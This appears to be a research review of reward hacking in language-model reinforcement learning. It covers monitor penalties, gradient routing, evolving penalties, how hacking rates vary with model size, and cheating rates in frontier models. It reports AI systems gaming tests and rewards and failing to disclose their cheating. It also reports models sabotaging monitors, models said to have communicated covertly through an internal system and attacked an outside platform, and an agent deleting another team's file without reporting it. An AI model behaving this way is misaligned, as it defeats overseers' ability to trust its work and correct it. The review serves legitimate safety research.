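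Penalties can work well when the monitor covers the hacks the policy uses. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained another Qwen3-8B policy on competition programming problems, with a monitor that reads the policy's internal activations as it writes code. Strong penalties cut cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. The policy kept producing honest, correct solutions, and the monitor stayed accurate as the policy changed.

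But the hacks in that environment were fairly uniform. Where the policy could edit the tests, 98.2% of the cheating attempts in the held-out data involved changing them, so a monitor that recognized test editing had few other kinds of hacks to miss. Ward and colleagues' results differed at the same number of parameters, which suggests that the monitor's coverage can matter more than the size of the policy.

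Jiang and colleagues also found that developers can accidentally create a blind spot by training a monitor only on successful hacks. Such monitors were poor at recognizing failed attempts. Their scores for ranking attempted shortcuts above honest work on the same problem were between 0.13 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on attempts, whether or not they succeeded, raised the scores to at least 0.96. Since a little more practice can turn a failed attempt into a successful one, a monitor that recognizes attempts can catch the hack before it starts earning reward.

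### Gradient routing

Ward and colleagues propose using the same imperfect monitor without changing the reward. Their method, GRAFT, lets the policy learn the flagged hacks but confines what it learns to a part of the model that they later remove. GRAFT is a form of gradient routing, a technique that controls which parameters each training update can change.

Training starts by freezing the original model and adding two small sets of new neurons, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two together add about 0.7% to the number of parameters. Training then repeats these steps:

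1. The policy produces outputs with both adapters switched on, and each output earns the ordinary proxy reward.
2. If the monitor flags an output, the update changes only the forget adapter, at double strength.
3. If the monitor does not flag it, the update changes both adapters.
4. The retain adapter also trains alone on separate tasks where cheating is impossible, so that it learns to work without the other.

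At the end, the developer deletes the forget adapter and deploys the rest.

In the arithmetic puzzle, the policy rewrote the test in up to 38% of its outputs while both adapters were on. After the deletion, it hacked in 1.6%, counting every family, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. Its solve rate on a version of the puzzle without loopholes rose by about 16 percentage points, matching the best of the other methods. In a control experiment, Ward and colleagues trained two adapters without the monitor and deleted one. That policy still hacked in about 22% of its outputs, so deleting part of a model is not enough by itself.

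The method prevents even hacks that the monitor never flags. In the puzzle, this is probably because the policy could rewrite the test freely and already earned the full reward that way. Deleting the number check added little reward, so g was close to zero for the unflagged families and they never became common. A penalty instead makes the flagged hack worthless, which leaves the unflagged ones as the best remaining way to cheat.

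This explanation does not cover every result. In some of the small tasks, the policy produced unflagged hacks throughout training, but they still mostly disappeared when the researchers deleted the forget adapter. The adapter may have learned something general about cheating from the flagged hacks, and so also absorbed much of what the policy would have learned from the unflagged ones. Ward and colleagues consider this possible but have little direct evidence for it.

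Discarding flagged outputs is a simpler way to keep the monitor out of the reward, but it works less well. In the small tasks, policies trained this way still hacked, almost entirely in ways the monitor did not flag. *Steering RL Training*, which describes related experiments on a 4-billion-parameter policy, reports that hacking increased slowly even when a perfect monitor removed every successful hack. The policy kept trying to overwrite the test function in answers that were also correct, and those answers stayed in the training data. The final hacking rate was only 0.9%, compared with about zero under a penalty with the same perfect monitor.

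Ward and colleagues also lowered the monitor's detection rate for the flaggable hacks in the small tasks, from 100% to as little as 10%. GRAFT produced less hacking than the penalty at every detection rate, though often with worse task performance. The inequality suggests why random misses are less damaging to a penalty than a blind spot. In this test they fixed the penalty at 2, so even at 10% detection a flaggable word in the banana task drew an average penalty of 0.2, twice its bonus, while "indeed" still drew no penalty.

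GRAFT has clear weaknesses. In a variant of a number-sorting task, the policy earned so much reward by copying the list unsorted that it almost stopped trying to sort. GRAFT could not teach the task without honest answers to reinforce, and a penalty did slightly better because it made copying less attractive. GRAFT's results also depended on which hacks were flagged. When Ward and colleagues swapped the flagged and unflagged words in an addition task, the policy trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed.

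Leaving out the training on tasks without loopholes made no significant difference in the arithmetic puzzle, but it reduced performance to nearly zero in two of the six small tasks. Developers may struggle to find enough tasks that they know to be free of loopholes. Inoculation prompting worked as well as GRAFT in a version of the puzzle where only half of the prompts allowed cheating, and it needs neither a second adapter nor a monitor during training.

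Researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter model supervised training on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, and labelled a random fifth of the sessions with hacks. When later told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while the untrained model and one trained on data with every hack removed each cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, models trained with most methods, including GRAFT, hacked in fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the benefit in normal use is unclear. The test used one training run per method, and because the labelling was random, it didn't test a monitor that consistently misses one kind of hack.

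Gradient routing also resembles adversarial training less than a penalty does, because the model learns the wrong behavior before developers remove it. The finding that larger classifiers need fewer attacked examples therefore gives little guidance on how well GRAFT would work in larger policies.

### Adding penalties during training

Another way to deal with a monitor's blind spot is to keep looking for the hacks it misses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Dynalize. The method is meant for tasks where no program can check the answer and the proxy reward comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The policy can raise its reward by picking up habits that the reward model happens to score highly.

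Every five training steps, a language model called the proposer reads 32 recent outputs, two from each of 16 groups, along with the reward model's scores and which outputs scored above their group's average. It looks for bad habits in the above-average outputs, which training is about to reinforce. If it finds the same habit in at least two groups, it can write a new penalty describing that habit. Another check rejects descriptions that repeat an existing penalty, and each round adds at most one penalty.

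A smaller language model, the judge, then compares every output with all the active penalties. The training reward is

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

When none of the sampled outputs in a step triggers a penalty, the program drops it. The proposer works in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

Baldo and colleagues tested the method on a 35-billion-parameter policy in two tasks. In clinical counselling, the policy wrote the next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on readers' preferences. Neither task has an exact true reward, so the researchers estimated quality with separate benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for writing.

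| Task and method | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score after 200 steps | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When the reward model was used alone, its score kept rising while the benchmark score fell, a sign of reward hacking. Dynalize's scores peaked higher on both benchmarks and then fell less.

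The habits were often trivial in a single response and harmful only when repeated. Training on the reward model alone increased the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Under Dynalize, "Okay" spread at the same pace until the program added a penalty that explicitly covered it. The existing penalties did not prevent the new habit, much as patching one exploit in KataGo did not protect it from the next.

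By the end of training, over 90% of the counselling replies from the policy without penalties showed at least one of the 20 habits the proposer had found, with more than four per reply on average. Dynalize reduced the average to fewer than two. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalized, but the most common ones continued at low rates. One reason may be that, under the inequality, a habit still increases total reward if it raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5 times the chance that the judge detects it, and the method never increases the 0.5 multiplier.

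Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs of responses that favoured replies without the listed habits, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. The benchmark score of a policy trained on it rose and fell as before, and the policy developed mostly different habits because it now exploited different faults in the reward model. The new reward model was also no better at predicting preferences in general, with 78.6% accuracy compared with 78.5%.

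The results call for caution, partly because the counselling comparison rests on one training run with Dynalize and one without. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmark, though two other language models confirmed the ranking for counselling. The proposer can also be wrong about what counts as a flaw. For example, it penalized phrasing questions tentatively, which a psychologist might sometimes want. The method also needs a judge to read every output, which adds to the cost of training.

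### Comparison with the pool of attacked examples

Dynalize resembles adversarial training more closely than a fixed penalty does, because its set of corrections grows as the model changes. The pool of attacked examples in Howe and colleagues' training loop grew similarly, but the two methods collect different things and find them in different ways.

| | Pool of attacked examples | Dynalize's list of penalties |
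|---|---|---|
| Contents | Individual inputs with their correct labels | Written descriptions of bad habits |
| Growth | 200 examples in every round | At most one description every five steps |
| Search | An attack aimed at the current model | A language model reading a small sample of outputs |
| Removal | None, but training uses older examples less | A penalty goes when no sampled output triggers it |

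A description can cover far more cases than an example because the judge applies it to every later output. This may make up for the list's slow growth. But for the same reason, one mistaken description can penalize good responses throughout training, whereas a mislabelled email affects only the batches that include it.

Removing old penalties saves the judge work but lets the penalized habits return. In creative writing, the proposer added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, the program later dropped it, and the proposer had to add it again at step 45. Howe and colleagues guard against this forgetting by keeping old attacks in their pool.

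The largest difference is that an attack on a spam filter searches for anything that makes the filter fail, however unusual, while Dynalize's proposer can detect only what the policy already does fairly often. If a hack appears independently in 10% of outputs, a sample of 32 will contain it in at least two groups about 84% of the time. At 1% of outputs, this falls to about 4%, and at 0.1% to about one in 2,000. A hack that increases reward will usually spread until the proposer can find it, but by then the policy has learned it. If a hack stays rare, it may never qualify for a penalty, even if a single use would do serious harm.

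## Reward hacking in policies of different sizes

Nearly all the penalty experiments described so far used only one policy size per task. In 2026, other researchers trained policies of several sizes, but without a hack penalty. They found no consistent relationship between policy size and hacking. Hacking rose with size on programming problems but fell on questions about pictures. On medical questions, policies of every size exploited a weak grader to about the same extent.

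### How often larger policies hack

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to solve competition programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three loopholes. For example, a solution could return an object for which every comparison returns true. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and below 10% on a complete set. At the end of training, the hacking rate was 8% at 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion.

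A steady rise fits these results almost as well as the threshold-like pattern that Beigi and colleagues describe. Each doubling of size multiplied the odds of a hack by about 2.9 between the two smaller models and by about 2.0 between the two larger ones.

The difference between the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter results may also not be due to size alone. The 7-billion figures match those the paper gives elsewhere for a base model, one without extra training to follow instructions, while the 14-billion model had that training. To test how well the policies understood the loopholes, the researchers showed each policy a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each program solved the task, whether an incomplete test would accept it, and why. The score is the share of programs for which two judge models rated all three answers highly. It was 0.62 for the 7-billion base model, 0.74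 for its instruction-trained version and 0.78 for the 14-billion model, so the gain shrinks from 0.16 to 0.04 when both models are instruction-trained.

The difference in hacking rate between models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is larger and harder to dismiss. Base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families all hacked in 45% to 50% of their outputs. But the low rate comes from a single small model, which might have started hacking later with more training. Even the 14-billion policy took about 164 steps to start hacking regularly. *SimHack* (2026), which introduces a method for predicting when hacking will begin, reports that this point shifts with model size. Beigi and colleagues gave every model the same training budget, so a model that started hacking late would show a low rate.

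Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite trend in Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take pictures and text. The policy receives a picture and a question, and should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The basic reward depends only on whether the policy answers or refuses, apart from small adjustments for length and repetition.

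| | Policy answers | Policy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Risky question | −3 | +3 |

This reward has two flaws. It ignores the content of an answer, so an irrelevant reply to a harmless question earns as much as a good one. It also favours refusing in doubtful cases. If a question has probability r of being risky, the average reward is 4.5r − 1.5 for refusing and 1.5 − 4.5r for answering, so refusing scores higher whenever r is above one third.

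A 235-billion-parameter model judged the replies to 320 test questions, counting needless refusals and generic or irrelevant answers as hacks. The policies' hacking rate fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. Almost all of the decline came between 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Training on the basic reward still made replies worse at the largest size, 32 billion parameters. The judge scored 54.9% of that policy's replies below those the same model had given before reinforcement learning. At both 2 and 32 billion parameters, hacks were more common among replies whose reward had risen with training than among all replies, so the hacking was not just left over from the original models.

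In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a checklist of points a good answer should meet. A language model called the verifier decided which points the answer met, and the reward was the weighted share met. For the comparison of sizes, the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, a relatively weak grader. Three frontier models formed a reference panel that took no part in training.

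Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share of the points newly credited by the verifier that the whole panel rejected. The rate began near 39% at every policy size and rose by about 25 percentage points. But the panel scored the larger policies' answers higher.

The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited points that are undeserved, so policies with equal rates may not have hacked equally often. The rate can rise when a policy runs out of honest improvements, even if it gains less from the verifier's mistakes. For example, if a policy gains 60 deserved and 40 undeserved points in one interval, then 15 deserved and 25 undeserved points in a later one, its exploitation rate rises from 40% to 62.5%.

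The largest policy may have been able to train for longer before exploitation outweighed real progress. The panel's scores peaked at step 250 of 475 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and step 200 of 450 for the 14-billion one, but at the final checkpoint, step 400, for the 32-billion one. With only one training run per size, this difference could also be due to chance.

### Why the rates disagree

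A larger policy is usually better both at doing the task and at finding ways to cheat. Whether it hacks more than a smaller policy depends partly on which of these abilities limited the smaller one.

On the picture questions, even the smallest policy can hack the reward by refusing or giving a vague answer. A larger policy probably recognizes more of what the picture shows, which leaves fewer doubtful cases where refusing earns more reward than answering. In the programming environment, the policy has to find a working exploit before training can reinforce it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 0.10 on the loophole test, which suggests that it seldom found one.

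A test of finished models supports the idea that the difficulty of a hack matters. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a version of the word game Wordle in which the solution was in a file that the model could look for. The test had six levels of difficulty, from a file in plain view to an encrypted one buried among many folders. Models cheated less as the file became harder to reach, and two of the five cheated every time at the easiest level and never at the others. The harder levels may have made models search less, as well as making the file harder to find, so the result does not measure ability alone.

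On the medical questions, a policy could benefit from the verifier's mistakes without discovering a particular trick. In about 33% of the undeserved credits that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, the rubric required two things and the answer contained only one. In another 21%, the answer was on the right general topic but did not make the required claim. A policy of any size can get such credits by mentioning more topics, which may be why exploitation grew by similar amounts at all three sizes.

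These results do not fit Millidge's distinction between simple and complex hacks. A stock refusal and an object that compares equal to everything are both simple in his sense, because each takes few words to describe and works on many problems. Yet larger policies hacked less in the environment that allowed the refusal and more in the one that allowed the object. How hard a hack is to discover may therefore matter separately from how simple it is to describe.

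Task difficulty also affects hacking. Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems to the training data reduced hacking, and a fixed set of problems is easier for a larger policy. But a policy that can solve many problems may still learn to hack. Beigi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter policy reached a 49% pass rate on the complete tests around step 100, then fell to 12% as it hacked more, because hacking still earned more reward.

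The effect of model size can depend on the training algorithm, even when the task, the reward and the models are the same. Yao and colleagues tested this with an extreme reward that was highest for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the question.

| Algorithm | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) | 48–53% | 48–53% | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% | 67–68% |
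| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |

GRPO is the group-based method described in the opening section. RLOO compares each output with the average of the others in its group, and DAPO changes the limits on how far one update can move the policy. Hacking fell substantially with size only under DAPO. A developer who had used GRPO or RLOO would have concluded that size made almost no difference.

### How much a countermeasure helps at each size

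A policy's hacking rate is separate from how well a countermeasure works, but it limits how many percentage points of hacking the countermeasure can remove. In the programming environment, a perfect countermeasure would remove 8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 65 points at 14 billion. Measured in points, it would seem to work about eight times better in the larger policy, even though it would eliminate hacking in both.

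The nearest published measurement of how a countermeasure's effect changes with policy size comes from Yao and colleagues, who trained each of their four models again with an improved reward. This reward gives the decision to answer or refuse less weight and adds a term for content:

content score = 3 × √(share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply)

The improved reward gives a reply to a harmless question 0.5 for being an answer and another 1.5 if it contains a quarter of the reference answer's words. An answer with none of those words gets only the 0.5, and a refusal loses 0.75 before any credit for matching words. This reduces the reward for both vague answers and needless refusals.

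The table compares the two rewards. The reductions are calculated from the published hacking rates. The margins of error are approximate 95% limits, calculated by treating the replies under the two rewards as separate random samples of 320.

| Policy size | Basic reward | Improved reward | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 17.1 ± 7 | 40% |
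| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 16.6 ± 7 | 50% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 4.6 ± 6 | 24% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 6.4 ± 6 | 35% |

The improved reward reduced hacking in the two larger policies by only about a third as many percentage points as in the two smaller ones. This difference is too large to come from the choice of test questions alone. Much of it arises because the larger policies hacked less under the basic reward, so there was less hacking to remove.

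The relative reductions were somewhat smaller in the larger policies, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true proportion could be the same at every size. At 8 billion parameters, the data are also compatible with no effect. Reductions in the odds of a hack followed a similar pattern, with factors of 2.2, 2.5, 1.4 and 1.7 in order from the smallest policy to the largest. Larger policies show no sign of benefiting proportionally more. Howe and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their 2025 study of adversarial training.

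The benefit of switching from the basic reward to the improved one seems to decline less with policy size when measured by the judge's quality scores than by the reduction in hacking. Training with the basic reward lowered the average quality score, on a scale from 0 to 10, by 0.98 at 2 billion parameters and by 0.64 at 32 billion. Training with the improved reward raised it by 0.21 and 0.22, respectively. The benefit of switching was 1.19 points in the smallest policy and 0.86 in the largest, a decline of about a quarter. The reduction in hacking, measured in percentage points, declined by more than 60% between the same two policies.

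When Yao and colleagues added questions whose risk was unclear, the improved reward still reduced hacking by 17.5 points at 2 billion parameters and 19.4 at 4 billion, which strengthens the result for small policies. However, they report only one rate for each combination of size and reward, so the margins in the table don't account for variation between training runs. They also used lower numerical precision for the 2-billion model in supervised training before reinforcement learning, so it differs from the others in more than size.

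The more basic limitation is that Yao and colleagues redesigned the reward instead of penalizing detected hacks. The new reward uses a reference answer to convey what a good reply should contain, which a hack penalty does not do. It also needs no monitor, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a larger policy gets better at evading one.

A third reward in the same study is closer to a penalty. It adds a bonus for mentioning objects in the picture and, to catch invented details, deducts points for words that appear neither in the reference answer nor in a list of those objects. Although each difference is within the margin of error, hacking was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher with this reward than with the improved reward at all four policy sizes. Yao and colleagues think that policies collected the bonus by naming objects without using what the picture showed. Because the bonus and the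 deduction were introduced together, the experiment does not isolate the deduction's effect. Still, this word-matching check did not become useful as the policy grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters.

In a separate experiment on questions about charts, a better check, in which a strong model judged whether each reply fitted the picture, reduced the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The difference is small, but it suggests that the reliability of the check matters.

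Mahmoud and colleagues found that using a better verifier had a larger effect. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the exploitation rate on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21%, whereas with GPT-4o-mini it rose from 39% to 65%. They did not train the larger policies with the better verifier, so we can't calculate how this effect changes with policy size.

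Even the better verifier could not correct for what the rubric left out. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded accuracy or the absence of a fault. Judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they compared them without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer and less accurate. A larger policy trained on this rubric would have the same incentive to include more, however good its verifier.

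Beigi and colleagues ran their most direct test of a countermeasure only on the 14-billion-parameter policy. When it was hacking in about 40% of its outputs, they switched the reward to the complete tests, which is close to a penalty of 1 with perfect detection. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and the rate climbed back to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The policy's score on the loophole test stayed at about 0.73 throughout, so it had stopped using the exploits without losing the ability to recognize them.

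The researchers also closed two of the three loopholes at a time. After 60 more steps, the policy was using the remaining loophole in 49% to 61% of its outputs, depending on which one was left. Like the policy in Ward and colleagues' experiment, it switched to whatever still earned reward. A smaller policy might switch more slowly because it has more trouble finding another exploit, or it might have too few honest solutions to fall back on. The researchers changed the reward at only one policy size, so they could not test either possibility.

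### Reusing a fix on a larger model

Developers often work out a training method on a small model and then apply it to a larger one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well this works for ten kinds of misbehavior. In this project, part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, AI agents designed the training methods. They tried many methods on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, with about 30 minutes of training for each, and refined those that scored best.

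Reward hacking was one of the ten failures, along with sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, the researchers repeated a leading method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They then tested on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvement held for all ten.

For reward hacking, the small model was Qwen3.5-2B, so the larger one had at most about 9 billion parameters. The benchmarks measured whether a model exploits a stand-in for the user's goal, for instance by tampering with its grading rubric. The unseen benchmark used text adventure games in which earning points can conflict with behaving ethically. None of these tests involved a policy that had learned its hacks through reinforcement learning, and the training methods were not limited to penalties.

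A method that still works in a larger model may work less well there. Yao and colleagues' improved reward still reduced hacking at 32 billion parameters, but by far fewer points than at 2 billion. Chen and colleagues also ran longer searches on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they used a different list of ten failures that did not include reward hacking, so those searches are not evidence that the reward hacking result holds in larger models.

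The choice of tests affected how widely a fix worked. In one prompt injection experiment, the agents worked with only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. This resembles a penalty that covers a single hack family, and a developer who measured only the benchmark used in the search would not notice the poor results on the other two.

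The fix for reward hacking may also have reduced other abilities. The small model's score on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points, although the test was too small to rule out chance. Chen and colleagues did not check whether any of the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap, because a model that avoids hacks after brief corrective training can learn them again if later training rewards them.

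## Frontier models after training against reward hacking

Frontier models are probably much larger than the ones on which Chen and colleagues tested their fix for reward hacking. Several frontier models released in late 2026 cheat much less in some tests than earlier ones did. But each new release differs from the last in far more than size or training penalties, so these results are hard to interpret.

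### Countermeasures in large training runs

The closest thing to controlled evidence comes from a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which examined a large model that learned to reward hack in production reinforcement learning and compared ways to limit the damage. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that as the model learned to hack, it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then removed this misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

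Safety training of this kind usually consists mostly of conversations, so chats resemble the training data more than long tasks with tools do. Howe and colleagues' classifiers were similarly weak against junk text at the start of a prompt. A developer who tested Anthropic's model only in chats would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

Inoculation prompting was more successful, but because it permits hacking during training, its success is not evidence that penalties work. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it as one defence among several. Rogero adds that researchers don't fully understand why it works, and cites later work on misbehavior that stays hidden until a particular context triggers it.

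There is less evidence on penalties in large models. Rogero, drawing on work by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that monitoring coding agents for particular patterns of hacking and penalizing those patterns reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it. The monitor may have missed the remaining hacks entirely, or it may have caught them only some of the time, with a penalty too small to discourage them.

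Developers also block hacks outright. When the Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions while training a coding model, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. In a more serious case in 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

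OpenAI's experience does not directly test penalties, because OpenAI closed loopholes rather than lowering the reward for using them. It does suggest that a frontier model can keep its tendency to look for new exploits after its developer fixes the known ones. Rogero argues that training had reinforced that tendency for as long as the exploits succeeded.

Hacking rates can also vary greatly between models of the same size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from the same base model by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero hacked substantially more often on identical tasks. Parameter count cannot explain the difference, but the comparison does not show which part of the models' training after the base model caused it.

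### Hack rates across releases

A set of notes titled *Reward Hacking* records figures from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview. The card compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so a model could either admit failure or cheat. Anthropic ran the tasks with and without an instruction not to hack. The last column gives the relative reduction, calculated from the published rates.

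| Impossible task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% | 47% |
| Computer use, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% | 45% |
| Computer use, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% | 88% |

Mythos Preview hacked less than Opus 4.6 in every condition, but the gap was much larger when the prompt included an instruction not to hack. On the computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction than without it. Much of the improvement therefore seems to be in how the models respond to the instruction. This helps developers who can include such an instruction in every prompt, but Mythos Preview still hacked in more than a third of cases on the coding tasks without the instruction.

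The most recent comparison across companies is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan on December 1, 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan's definition of a hack includes more than scoring points without doing the task. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of program files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

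The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with others reported by InternetUA in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
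| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The two Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which suggests progress between generations. But Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line, so the models may differ in more than generation. One Gemini 4 model also cheated more than twice as much as the other. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which reduces the chance that developers trained on them, though a model may still recognize the style of a test.

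Other tests from 2026 had much less favourable results, although most used older models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models cheated in a July test of cybersecurity tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most would not admit it when asked. Rogero cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In Anthropic's own tests, the same model's rate was between 24% and 45%. Rates were lower for the 13 frontier models tested on Thaman's benchmark, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Rogero notes that models which do not hack on standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions, so a rate of zero may apply only to the tasks in the test.

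Studies of released models also disagree about whether more capable models hack more. According to Rogero, the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench gave the same result, except for Anthropic's Claude models, while SpecBench found that more capable models hack less. The exceptions for particular developers suggest that capability alone does not determine hacking. Training methods may account for some of them, but the benchmarks also use different tasks and definitions, so comparing their results cannot establish the cause.

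### Chess and ambiguous tasks

A low hack rate also depends on what counts as a hack, which is disputed in the case of one chess test. Dean Valentine told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the aim was to measure "your ability" to beat the best chess programs, and that only a win scored a point. Astra had access to Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, but was not told whether it could use it. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports a close replication in which Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed this use in its final output.

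Hoang then asked whether Astra had broken a rule it understood or had read "your ability" to include its tools. OpenAI had trained the model to use tools, so the second reading was at least plausible. Hoang changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a file that defined this as relying on one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, without mentioning engines. In all five games, Astra read the file first, never used the engine, and lost.

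Hoang also looked for the shortest wording with this effect, trying 41 versions three times each and then running ten new games with each of the five most promising.

| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "Your ability", as in the original test | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own ability", with the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning", with no definition | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
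| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

This result is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the full definition had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 53,130 chance that the only five games without the engine were the five with the definition. Five games are still too few to estimate precisely how often the model uses the engine when given the definition, since a model that used it 45% of the time would avoid it in all five about one time in 20.

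The result weakens the claim that Astra knowingly broke a rule in the original test, but it doesn't make the original behavior harmless. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long points out that Hoang could try many wordings and see which one worked, whereas a user with a real task needs to know beforehand that the AI will do what was intended. Astra's failure to disclose the engine also doesn't settle whether it knew that using it was wrong, since a model that thought the engine was allowed might see no reason to mention it.

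Ambiguous tasks are a particular problem for hack penalties because the monitor's verdict depends on an interpretation that the policy may never have been given. If developers penalized engine use under the original wording, Astra might learn what they meant by "your ability", but it might also learn to avoid tools in tasks where they are welcome. A spam email with junk text and the arithmetic puzzle are not ambiguous in this way.

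The scoring rule makes the penalty harder to set. In Hoang's replication, Astra averaged 0.95 points per game with the engine and, under the full definition, zero without it. Even if a monitor caught every use of the engine, the penalty would therefore have to exceed 0.95 points per game to make honest play the better choice. Clarifying the prompt avoided the need to set a penalty in this test, because Astra followed the clarified instruction even though it then lost every game.

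Clearer instructions do not always reduce reward hacking. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR test in which reward hacking occurred in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% when the prompt also asked the model not to cheat. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for this hacking, since a direct request not to cheat did not lower the rate.

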